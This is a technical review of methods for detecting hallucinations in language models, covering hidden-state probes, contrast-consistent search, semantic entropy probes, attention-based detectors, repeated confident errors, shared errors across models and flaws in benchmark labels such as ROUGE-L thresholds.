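In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained SAPLMA, an early probe for false statements, on 6,084 true and false sentences about six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false sentences by swapping entries in a table, so "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". "Lying" does not describe this experiment well, because the model was only reading sentences that other people had prepared.

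SAPLMA is a small neural network with three hidden layers. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not learn facts about the test topic during training. Average accuracy was 71% with activations from layer 20 of 32 in OPT-6.7b and 83% with activations from layer 16 in Llama 2 7B. Accuracy with Llama 2 ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% when trained on sentence vectors from BERT, a much smaller network, so the wording of the sentences alone does not explain SAPLMA's accuracy.

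The layer-20 probe's accuracy fell to 60% on 245 sentences that OPT had generated, and the best layer reached only 64%. The probe classified about 70% of the sentences as true, although only 49% were. Using some of the sentences to choose a better threshold raised the best accuracy to 71%, but that requires labels for the new text.

### The tokens that state the answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that much of the signal is in the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The probe's accuracy was high just after the question, dropped as the model wrote its introductory words, and peaked at the answer.

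The table gives AUROC for two of their models. The last row uses only the lowest raw score that the model gave to any token of the exact answer, without a probe.

| Signal | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token written | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
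| Lowest token score, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Probing the exact answer always helped, though by only two points on Llama 3's trivia answers. On Mistral's trivia answers, the probe at the end of the question did better than the one on the last generated token, so much of what a probe detects may be the difficulty of the question. The method also needs a second language model to find the exact answer, and a biography with thirty claims has no single exact answer.

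### Contrast-consistent search

Several methods try to do without labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It completes each yes-no question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records a hidden state for each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that the probe cannot merely learn which word came last. The probe gives each version a probability of being true, and training minimises

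L = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

averaged over all questions. The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. If p(yes) = 0.9 and p(no) = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas two answers of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets. The models' own answers, adjusted for a bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Because CCS's loss stays the same if true and false are swapped, Burns and colleagues used the labels to pick the assignment with the higher accuracy, which helped CCS a little.

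When the prompt began with questions followed by wrong answers, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. The model's hidden states still contained information about the right answers that its output no longer reflected. But these prompts did not mislead most of the models, so the evidence for this comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

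Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss does not distinguish truth from other features. If the questions are split into two groups in any way, such as by whether they contain an even number of letters, a probe that gives p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 in one group and the reverse in the other has a loss of zero.

Such a probe might be impossible to learn in practice, so they also ran experiments. They ended each prompt about a film review with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of its probes instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a more realistic test, a character called Alice gave an opinion on each review, and the probes learned to detect her opinion. *Cluster-norm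 for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the same weakness. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent difference need not reflect knowledge.

CCS is also awkward to use as a detector. Azaria and Mitchell point out that someone has to turn each generated statement into a question first, and that the method needs training data from the same topic.

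### Spread in the hidden states

EigenScore, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, introduced, applies the idea behind semantic entropy to hidden states. The generator answers a question ten times, and the detector takes the middle-layer hidden state of each answer's last token. It computes the covariance matrix of these K = 10 vectors, which records how closely each pair of answers matches, and adds 0.001 along the diagonal to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The score is the average logarithm of the matrix's eigenvalues λ:

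E = (1/K) × (log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … + log λ_K)

The eigenvalues measure how far the answers spread in independent directions. If two answers have identical vectors of length 1, the eigenvalues are 2.001 and 0.001, and the score is −3.1. If the two vectors are at right angles, both eigenvalues are 1.001 and the score is about 0. The score is higher when the answers differ more, so a high score suggests hallucination. The method doesn't need an entailment model to group the answers.

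On CoQA and SQuAD, two sets of questions about passages, EigenScore's AUROC was up to 5.6 and up to 8.9 points higher, respectively, than that of a measure of shared words. On trivia, where most answers are one or two words, average token probability did best. EigenScore still needs ten answers, so it lacks the main advantage of a probe. In *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues found that access to a model's internals raised the best score a detector could reach but did not reliably improve detection.

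### Predicting semantic entropy

Semantic entropy probes need multiple sampled answers per question only during training. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each training question, computed their semantic entropy, and labelled each question "high" or "low". They then trained a logistic classifier to predict that label from the hidden state of a single answer. This training doesn't require anyone to check whether the answers are right.

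The probes predicted high entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, and did so fairly well even before the model had generated any text. To check that the probes were tracking the model's uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B trivia questions along with passages containing the answers. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores fell too, although it had not been trained on questions with passages. The highest AUROC values were less impressive because they came from a biomedical dataset with many yes-no questions. Such questions have few possible answers and therefore low entropy, so a probe could score well just by recognising them.

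These probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on truth labels when the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions. On new datasets, they outperformed the truth-label probes by 2 to 11 points of AUROC, depending on the model. Sampling ten answers still worked better than either kind of probe.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that semantic entropy probes and every other label-free method they tested performed near chance on HaluBench, while probes trained with labels reached 0.91. HaluBench is a hard test for uncertainty measures because another model wrote most of its false answers on request, and a generator's uncertainty about a question does little to show which of two prepared answers is false.

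### Attention to the source

When the generator has a source to work from, a detector can measure how much it uses it. A language model has many attention heads, each with its own attention weights. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang and colleagues, 2024) computes a ratio for each head and each new token:

lookback ratio = A_source / (A_source + A_answer)

In *LEMON* (2026), A_source is the average attention weight on the input tokens, and A_answer is the average on the answer tokens generated so far. Suppose 100 input tokens share 0.6 of a head's attention and 10 answer tokens share 0.4. The averages are 0.006 and 0.04, and the ratio of A_source to their sum is 0.13. A classifier uses the ratios from all the heads to estimate whether a stretch of text is hallucinated. This classifier was slightly more accurate than one trained on hidden states, and held up better when trained on question answering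 and tested on summaries, or the reverse.

A model can attend to the source and still produce content it learned in training. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) describes how ReDeEP, a 2025 detector, addresses this with two scores. The first measures how much certain attention heads copy from the source. The second measures how much the feed-forward layers, which seem to store much of what a model learned in training, add to the output. A low first score and a high second score suggest hallucination. ReDeEP's AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.733 for tokens and 0.746 for longer chunks. *SEReDeEP* (2025) proposes adding semantic entropy probes to these scores.

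Both detectors measure how much the model relies on the source, not whether its output agrees with the source. The RAGTruth answer that gave 20 to 32 weeks as the time for the best ultrasound pictures took its numbers from the right passage but attached them to the wrong statement. A detector that checks only whether the model neglected the source could easily miss this error.

### Invented names in long answers

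Most probes give one score to a short answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to score every token of a long answer as the model writes it. These probes target invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has clear boundaries in the text, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of a sentence.

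Obeso and colleagues had models write long answers full of detail. Claude 4 Sonnet then marked the entities in each answer and searched the web for them. An entity counted as hallucinated if the search did not support it or turned up too little evidence. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84% of them. In a second check on passages with 904 planted errors, Claude found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

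Every token in a hallucinated entity is labelled "hallucinated", even though only part of the entity may be wrong, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002". Training starts with a loss on every token's score, then gradually shifts to a loss on only the highest score in each entity. The probe can then give "born in" a low score as long as it gives the wrong digits a high one.

The probe reads a layer 95% of the way through the network. A second version also uses LoRA, which trains small additions to the layers below that one. This improves detection but can change what the model writes, so the training has to penalize such changes. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

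| Method | General long answers | Medical long answers | Trivia | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.706 | 0.645 | 0.812 | 0.780 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.604 | 0.810 | 0.793 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.948 | 0.864 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.983 | 0.875 |

The probes were not trained on medical answers or maths. Their lead on long answers may be somewhat overstated, because Claude labelled both the training and test answers, and only the probes could have learned its mistakes.

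The LoRA probe found 72% of the hallucinated entities in general long answers, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. If one entity in five were hallucinated, about 64% of the probe's flags would be correct. Obeso and colleagues also tried making the model stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score was too high. On a set of hard factual questions, reducing errors by a useful amount also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

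They also warn that many errors link real entities falsely, such as a biography crediting Marta Lind's Nobel Prize to the wrong work. The probes sometimes catch these errors because Claude occasionally marked whole phrases, but the method was not designed for them.

### A small model as reader

Singh and colleagues gave a source, a question and a finished answer to a small open model and classified that model's activations as it processed them, so they didn't need the generator's own activations.

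They computed eighteen kinds of signal, including how much each attention head attended to the source, how concentrated that attention was, and how strongly each feed-forward layer responded. They tested seven readers, from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each reader's best AUROC on RAGTruth was between 0.814 and 0.837, although the largest was eighteen times the size of the smallest. The smallest, a version of Qwen2.5, scored higher than four larger ones.

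Besides activations, each system used the score of a separate hallucination checker, the length of the answer relative to the source, and the share of words the two have in common. All seven readers had the checker's score and similar text measures available, which may partly explain why their results are so close. But Singh and colleagues report that the two attention signals accounted for more than 88% of the weight in one part of their classifier, so the activations probably matter a good deal.

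On LLM-AggreFact, Singh and colleagues' detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 67% to 70%, compared with 75% for MiniCheck, which compares the generated text with its source. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to their training data, because they cut its sources to 1,200 characters, while sources in the benchmark average about 3,000. Hussain and Kantarcioglu got much worse results on RAGTruth itself, where all 22 of their methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. They used 500 examples in total, while Singh and colleagues trained on more than 10,000 from RAGTruth, which may account for much of the difference.

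### Does the generator "know" it is wrong?

Azaria and Mitchell took their probe's success as a sign that a model has some internal notion of whether a sentence is true. The small reader models weaken that inference. None of them wrote the answers in RAGTruth, yet their activations helped to identify the wrong ones. Those activations must reflect a mismatch between source and answer that is present in the text, and a probe on the generator could be detecting the same mismatch.

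The argument is weaker when there is no source, because a model reading the answer must then rely on what it learned in training. Even so, Obeso and colleagues found that their probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC when applied to other models' answers.

Better evidence for hidden knowledge comes from cases where the output is wrong but the activations indicate the right answer, as with UnifiedQA and the misleading prompts. Orgad and colleagues tested this by having a model answer each question 30 times and using a probe to select the answer it rated most likely to be correct. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions, including ones the model usually got wrong. The activations can therefore contain information that would improve the answer, but extracting it required a classifier trained on labelled answers, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the generator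 can use it in the same way.

### Truth, confidence, familiarity or surface features

That experiment is also the best evidence that probes detect something close to truth. All 30 answers respond to the same question, so a probe that had learned only which questions are hard could not choose between them. SAPLMA's success on unseen topics also supports this, as does the success of Obeso and colleagues' probes on maths, where there are few names to invent. But Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained on one kind of task seldom outperformed token scores on another, which is evidence against a single internal marker of truth.

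Surface features explain some results. The "Banana" and "Shed" probes learned to detect a word, and some of the semantic entropy probes may have learned to spot yes-no questions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu showed that comparing the wording of answers, with no access to any model, gives an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, so a probe with a similar score there may have learned nothing deeper. SAPLMA did poorly on sentences that OPT generated, which suggests it had partly adapted to the neat sentences built from tables.

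The probes for invented names may be detecting unfamiliarity, since a name that does not exist is bound to be unfamiliar. Obeso and colleagues cite earlier studies that found directions in a model's activations marking whether it recognises an entity, and showed that these directions affect whether it answers or declines. SAPLMA also seems to respond to familiarity. It gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a 0.99 probability of being true, but gave only 0.05 to "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which uses a rare word for the same thing. Familiarity cannot fully explain its scores, however, because it gave the very familiar sentence "The Earth is flat" only 0.03.

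Kossen and colleagues argue that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, so it should be easier to find in hidden states than truth, which depends on the outside world. In their tests, probes predicted semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty, more accurately than correctness. Orgad and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They trained probes to recognise how a model behaves over 30 attempts at a trivia question. AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

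## Why do detectors miss errors that a model repeats with confidence?

If DeepSeek-V3 had given 3 July as Kalai's birthday all three times, comparing its answers would not have exposed the error. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. To find such errors, they take a model's greedy answer, which uses the most likely token at every step, and sample 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They classify a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples share its meaning, and as an inconsistent error if any sample differs in meaning.

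Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and the science questions in SciQ. Inconsistent errors fell sharply with model size, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes that larger models make.

That share depends on how a repeated error is defined. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) uses a looser definition, requiring only two of three samples to agree on a wrong answer. Under it, 59% to 77% of the hallucinations from Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were repeated, compared with 16% to 30% for Dream, a diffusion model that fills in masked tokens over many steps. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at wrong answers with a probability of at least 0.95 and found that over 68% of them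 persisted across ten new samples.

### Two drops with different causes

Tan and colleagues built two test sets from each dataset, with equal numbers of errors and of correct answers. The errors in one set were all inconsistent, and those in the other were all self-consistent. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
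| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on trivia | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The drop for semantic entropy follows from how self-consistent errors are defined. An error is self-consistent only if 15 samples share its meaning, so the ten samples that semantic entropy draws at the same temperature will nearly always share it too. Their entropy is then 0, the same as for a fact the model has learned perfectly. Suppose every self-consistent error and 90% of correct answers score 0. A random error then ties with a random correct answer 90% of the time and scores below it 10% of the time. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.45.

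A probe reads the hidden state of one answer and never receives the samples, so the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't determine how well it will detect them. Its drop from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that these errors resemble correct answers more closely than other errors do inside the network too. That fits the evidence that probes partly detect uncertainty, since the model is less uncertain about errors it repeats. But 0.79 is still far above guessing, so the hidden states must contain other useful information.

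Darshan and colleagues' first test had the same circularity, because they sorted errors by how well the samples agreed and then tested a detector that measured agreement. They found a gap of 0.35 to 0.46 in AUROC between varying and repeated errors. When they kept the sorting but compared the wording or overall meaning of whole responses, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29. Those measures still compare samples, so they ran a stricter test on two diffusion models, using a record of how a single answer took shape. The gap was about 0.1 on all three datasets for LLaDA, but it was statistically significant on only one for Dream. Repeated errors are therefore harder to detect even without comparing samples, but the difference is much smaller than in the first test.

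*The Alignment Paradox* also found a usable signal in single answers. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.95, comparing samples gave an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B, while the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities gave 0.69 and 0.73. Even when one token gets 95% of the probability, how the rest is spread over other tokens carries some information.

### Four kinds of error

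Chauhan's *DECK* sorts errors by whether repeated samples agree and whether the model gives the answer's tokens a high probability. The name comes from the four combinations: Drift, Entrenched, Confabulation and Knotted. The invented examples below assume that Marta Lind was born in 1956.

| Type | Samples agree | Token probability | Example | Detectors that should catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
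| Drift | no | high | "Marta Lind was born in Uppsala in 1958", then the same sentence with 1961 and with 1949 | comparing samples, LLM judge |
| Entrenched | yes | high | "1958" every time, with a probability of 0.97 | only an LLM judge with independent training |
| Confabulation | no | low | "1958", "1961" and "1949", each with a probability of about 0.2 | all three |
| Knotted | yes | low | 1958 every time, but in a different and unlikely wording | token probability, LLM judge |

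Drift can occur when confidence is averaged over a full sentence in which only the year varies, even though a model cannot give three different years a probability of 0.9 each. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the year has 0.2, the average log-probability is the same as if all ten tokens had 0.84.

Chauhan tested these predictions by running 15 detectors on short answers from Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 500 questions from each of four datasets. The first test covered errors on which an LLM judge and another detector disagreed. If the predictions are right, most of these should be errors that the other detector tends to miss. On Llama's answers to PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects, 72% of the disagreements between the judge and the best consistency detector were on Entrenched or Knotted errors, as predicted.

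On GPT-4o's answers to the same questions, 70% of the disagreements were Confabulations. The consistency detector flags every Confabulation by definition, so the judge missed these errors. Chauhan counts this result in the taxonomy's favour, but it is better evidence that judges miss many errors that simpler signals catch.

The second test checked whether different kinds of question produced the expected kinds of answer. Most did, but the counts include correct answers, which also tend to be consistent and probable. Answers about famous subjects mostly fell in the Entrenched cell, which is weak evidence for this reason. The results for obscure subjects are more informative. Between 38% and 50% of those answers fell in the Confabulation cell, but GPT-4o and Gemini also had about 30% in the Entrenched cell. Chauhan's explanation is that a model asked for an obscure person's occupation may repeatedly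 give a common answer such as "politician".

All the output-based detectors did badly on 500 unanswerable questions, which the models answered about 90% of the time. The best AUROC was 0.587 for Llama and 0.528 for GPT-4o and Gemini. Chauhan attributes this to fabrications that the models repeat with confidence, but the evidence of repetition is weak for GPT-4o and Gemini. Their answers were sorted by word-for-word matches, and although there were almost none, the threshold put every answer in the high-agreement group.

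The grading may also have lowered the scores. A response counted as correct only if it contained a phrase like "I don't know" or "no clear answer", so a sensible reply worded differently would count as a fabrication. Hidden states helped only a little: a probe trained on Llama's trivia answers had an AUROC on these questions of 0.43 at the last layer and 0.63 at layer 8. Of the four layers tested, only layer 8 was still distinguishable from chance after correction for multiple comparisons.

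These results cover only short answers from three models. A longer text, such as a biography, could contain both an Entrenched claim and a Confabulation, and Chauhan has not tested whether the predictions hold for individual claims.

### Confident errors about facts the model has learned

A model can be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then asked each one again after extra text, such as a child's request for help with a school project. When the new answer was wrong, they measured the model's certainty by token probability, the probability gap between the two most likely tokens, or semantic entropy. Between 10% and 40% of these wrong answers were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. For example,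 Llama 3.1 8B first answered that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride, but after the extra text it answered hydrogen, with a probability of 0.98.

Some of these answers may count as errors only because the grading was strict. In one of the paper's six examples, a model named Molly Parker instead of June Lockhart as the mother in *Lost in Space*, but Parker did play that part in the 2018 remake.

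In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with more natural prompts, including plain instructions to be accurate. Models gave wrong answers to 3% to 14% of the questions they could answer correctly, and were highly certain of 9% to 43% of those wrong answers. Confident errors therefore occurred on at most about 6% of the questions a model could answer correctly, and usually on far fewer.

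To check that the models had the knowledge, the researchers shifted the models' activations in a direction associated with correct answers. On trivia questions, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the models had answered correctly before, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions they had always got wrong. The difference supports the distinction between errors made despite having the knowledge and errors made without it, although most errors of both kinds remained.

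Unlike with the errors Tan and colleagues studied, the model answers correctly again when the prompt is plainer. Asking the question in several ways and comparing the answers should expose some of these errors. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes other errors that persist when the prompt changes. It argues that measuring uncertainty cannot find them and that detecting them may require checking answers against external knowledge.

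### When the wrong association wins

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for why a model gets a fact wrong even though it has learned it. In their example, the model must choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model chooses Clapton. They suggest that training text links Warner Bros. more strongly to Clapton than to Stewart, and that this association outweighs the condition that rules Clapton out.

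To test the role of frequency, researchers continued training three models on invented facts about 50 pairs of fictional people. The more often a fact appeared, the more it shifted later answers towards the person it described. The effect was large in one model, moderate in another and small in the third, Llama 3.2.

Their detector removes the phrase that most affects the model's choice and repeats the analysis on the rest. If "Warner Bros. Records" was misleading the model, removing it should make the model rely on the condition about the All-Stars and switch to Stewart. If the original answer was right, removing the decisive phrase should leave the model unsure. A classifier trained on these changes had an AUROC of 0.910 on questions about scientists whose facts Llama 3.1 8B could recall, compared with 0.518 for semantic entropy. But the detector needs labelled examples, two candidate answers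 and many runs of the model for each question.

Tong and colleagues divide errors into four types and match each to a detector. Detectors that use uncertainty or hidden states suit missing knowledge and unstable reasoning, external evidence suits false knowledge, and removing phrases suits distraction by the question. The results only partly fit this scheme. Distraction accounted for 11% of errors on trivia questions, yet removing phrases worked best on those questions, with an AUROC of 0.949. Either the method also detects something the explanation leaves out, or the errors were not sorted reliably.

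### Adding a second model

If a model's own hidden states make a repeated error look correct, another model's may not. Tan and colleagues give the question and the finished answer to a second model, train a probe on its hidden states, and combine the two probes' scores:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's score + λ × second model's score

The weight λ is chosen on held-out data. Using Qwen2.5 14B as the second model raises AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ from 0.79 to 0.87. The second model processes the answer once and generates no text, so the method takes much less computation than sampling.

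The idea came from the observation that models seldom repeat each other's errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. But Llama 70B is five times larger and probably answers many of those questions correctly, so the low overlap partly reflects a difference in ability.

The same is true of the gain in detection. The table gives AUROC on Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors. The model's own probe scored 0.825 on these errors.

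| Second model | Its probe alone | Both probes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

A larger model from the same family gives most of the improvement that a larger model from another family gives. Even the 3-billion-parameter models help a little, so a second model doesn't have to be better than the first to be useful.

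Training these probes requires labels. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) avoids the need for labels by measuring how improbable one model's answer is under a second model. The paper does not claim that this always works better than comparing samples.

### Do different models make the same errors?

Simhi and colleagues describe confident errors as "consistent across models and datasets", meaning that every model they tested made such errors. This doesn't contradict the 9.6% figure, which measures something different. The overlap they measured was between two prompts given to the same model. For Mistral's instruction-trained version, for example, the two sets of confident errors on trivia overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size.

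*HACK* does compare models, and its results agree with Tan and colleagues'. On questions that two models could both answer, their errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%. The comparison excludes questions that either model always gets wrong, so it misses misconceptions that both learned from similar training data.

Whether an error is repeated also depends on the model. Darshan and colleagues found 347 questions that both LLaDA and Dream got wrong. LLaDA mostly repeated one wrong answer on 248 of them, Dream did so on 84, and both did so on 67. By chance alone, the overlap would be about 60.

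Other studies find that models agree far more often on wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same answer if both are accurate overall or if they come from the same developer.

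These figures can be high even when the overlap that Tan and colleagues measured is low. Suppose one model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to each of 100 questions. A second model answers 85 of them correctly, gives the same wrong answer as the first on 10 and a different wrong answer on 5. The overlap is 10%, but the models agree on 67% of the questions they both get wrong. Multiple-choice questions also raise agreement because they offer only a few wrong answers.

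Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much a different second model should help. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

In tests with one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors (ρ) averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, that drop in correlation lowers the share both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but cutting each model's error rate to 15% lowers the share further, to 6.8%. Mixing families helped even less in the actual measurements, where the share fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with that probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another type. Using probes instead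 of the models' written verdicts lowered shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate; their errors were at least as strongly correlated.

Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without labels. They give two models the same pair of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both claims, each must be wrong about one. The check fails when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

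An LLM judge can share the generator's errors in the same way. In Chauhan's tests on trivia, GPT-4o judged its own answers with an AUROC of 0.573, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.651 on the same answers. Sonnet is a newer model, so its higher score could reflect ability more than independence. The PopQA results are better evidence that independence helps, because Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, judged GPT-4o's answers better than GPT-4o did, at 0.744 against 0.643. But Gemini, which is also from a different company, reached only 0.571, so a judge from another developer isn't always better.

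A detector that checks answers against external evidence does not have to rely on what either model has learned. When Tong and colleagues gave MiniCheck full profiles of the scientists and used it to compare the two candidate answers, its AUROC was 0.987 on the full set of questions, compared with 0.794 for removing phrases. The profiles contain the kinds of facts that the questions cover, so evidence from a search engine would rarely work as well.

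## How far can published accuracy figures be trusted?

An AUROC or F1 score measures a detector's performance on one set of answers, with one set of labels and one scoring rule. Changing any of these can move the score by more than the gap between competing detectors, and sometimes it changes which detector ranks first.

### Labels from word overlap

Many studies label answers automatically by counting the words that each one shares with a reference answer. The usual measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If that series has m words, the answer has a words and the reference has r words, then

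ROUGE-L = 2m / (a + r)

A common rule labels an answer hallucinated if its word overlap with the reference answer scores below 0.3. The score is twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in the two answers. Suppose the reference answer to a question about Marta Lind's birth is "1956". "She was born in 1956" has five words and scores 2/6, or 0.33, so it counts as correct. "Marta Lind was born in 1956" has six words and scores 2/7, or 0.29, so it counts as hallucinated. With a one-word reference, the rule labels every answer of six words or more hallucinated, even if it is accurate. The rule can also count a false answer as correct, since "Uppsala in 1958" scores 0.67 against the reference "Uppsala in 1956".

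*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared these labels with verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, which judged answers by meaning. To check both methods, three people judged 200 of Mistral 7B's answers to real Google queries. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled hallucinated were wrong, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. Each method caught 96% of the wrong answers. Both precision figures are probably too low for ordinary answers, because the sample deliberately included cases where the methods disagreed, so one of them had to be wrong.

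The table shows AUROC averaged over three question sets. Perplexity is another way of expressing average token probability, and effective rank measures how many independent directions the hidden states cover.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, word overlap | Llama 3.1 8B, LLM judge | Mistral 7B, word overlap | Mistral 7B, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
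| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

With word-overlap labels, effective rank performs best on Llama and EigenScore on Mistral, but semantic entropy performs best on both with the judge's labels. Some scores fell with the judge's labels, though perplexity and semantic entropy did slightly better on Llama.

The largest drop was for perplexity on Mistral's answers to the Google queries, from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues report this as 45.9%, which is the drop divided by the lower score. The drop is 31% of the starting score. Both percentages understate the decline, because guessing scores 0.5. Perplexity's margin over guessing shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters.

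Random labelling mistakes pull AUROC towards 0.5, but ROUGE-L's mistakes depend on the length of the answer. A detector whose score also varies with length can agree with the labels for that reason alone, which may help explain why bad labels raised so many scores. Janiak and colleagues found that the average length of a model's answers, or how much their lengths varied, often did as well as complex detectors, including semantic entropy. They also showed that repeating an answer changes its ROUGE score without changing any fact. By the formula above, "1956" written six times scores 0.29 instead of 1.

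Output length can still help detect hallucinations, for instance if a model writes longer answers to questions it can't answer correctly. A complicated detector should at least be more accurate than one that uses length alone.

Showing the models five sample answers taught them the expected format and reduced the problem. The drop in effective rank's score on Llama shrank from 0.127 to 0.029, but perplexity's score on Mistral still fell from 0.806 to 0.645.

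The judge's labels also have faults. Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, although "I don't know" contains no invented content. Li and colleagues left refusals out of *OpenHalDet*'s scores. A detector that spots refusals well would therefore do better in the first test than in the second.

### Answers that give themselves away

Accuracy figures can mislead even when the labels are correct, if the wrong answers look different from the right ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detectors on six datasets, using twelve open models. They report that in four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer, so the model reads prepared text instead of writing its own.

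One test of how much the wording alone reveals compared the words in an answer with those in the reference, giving rare words more weight. It used no language model, yet its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

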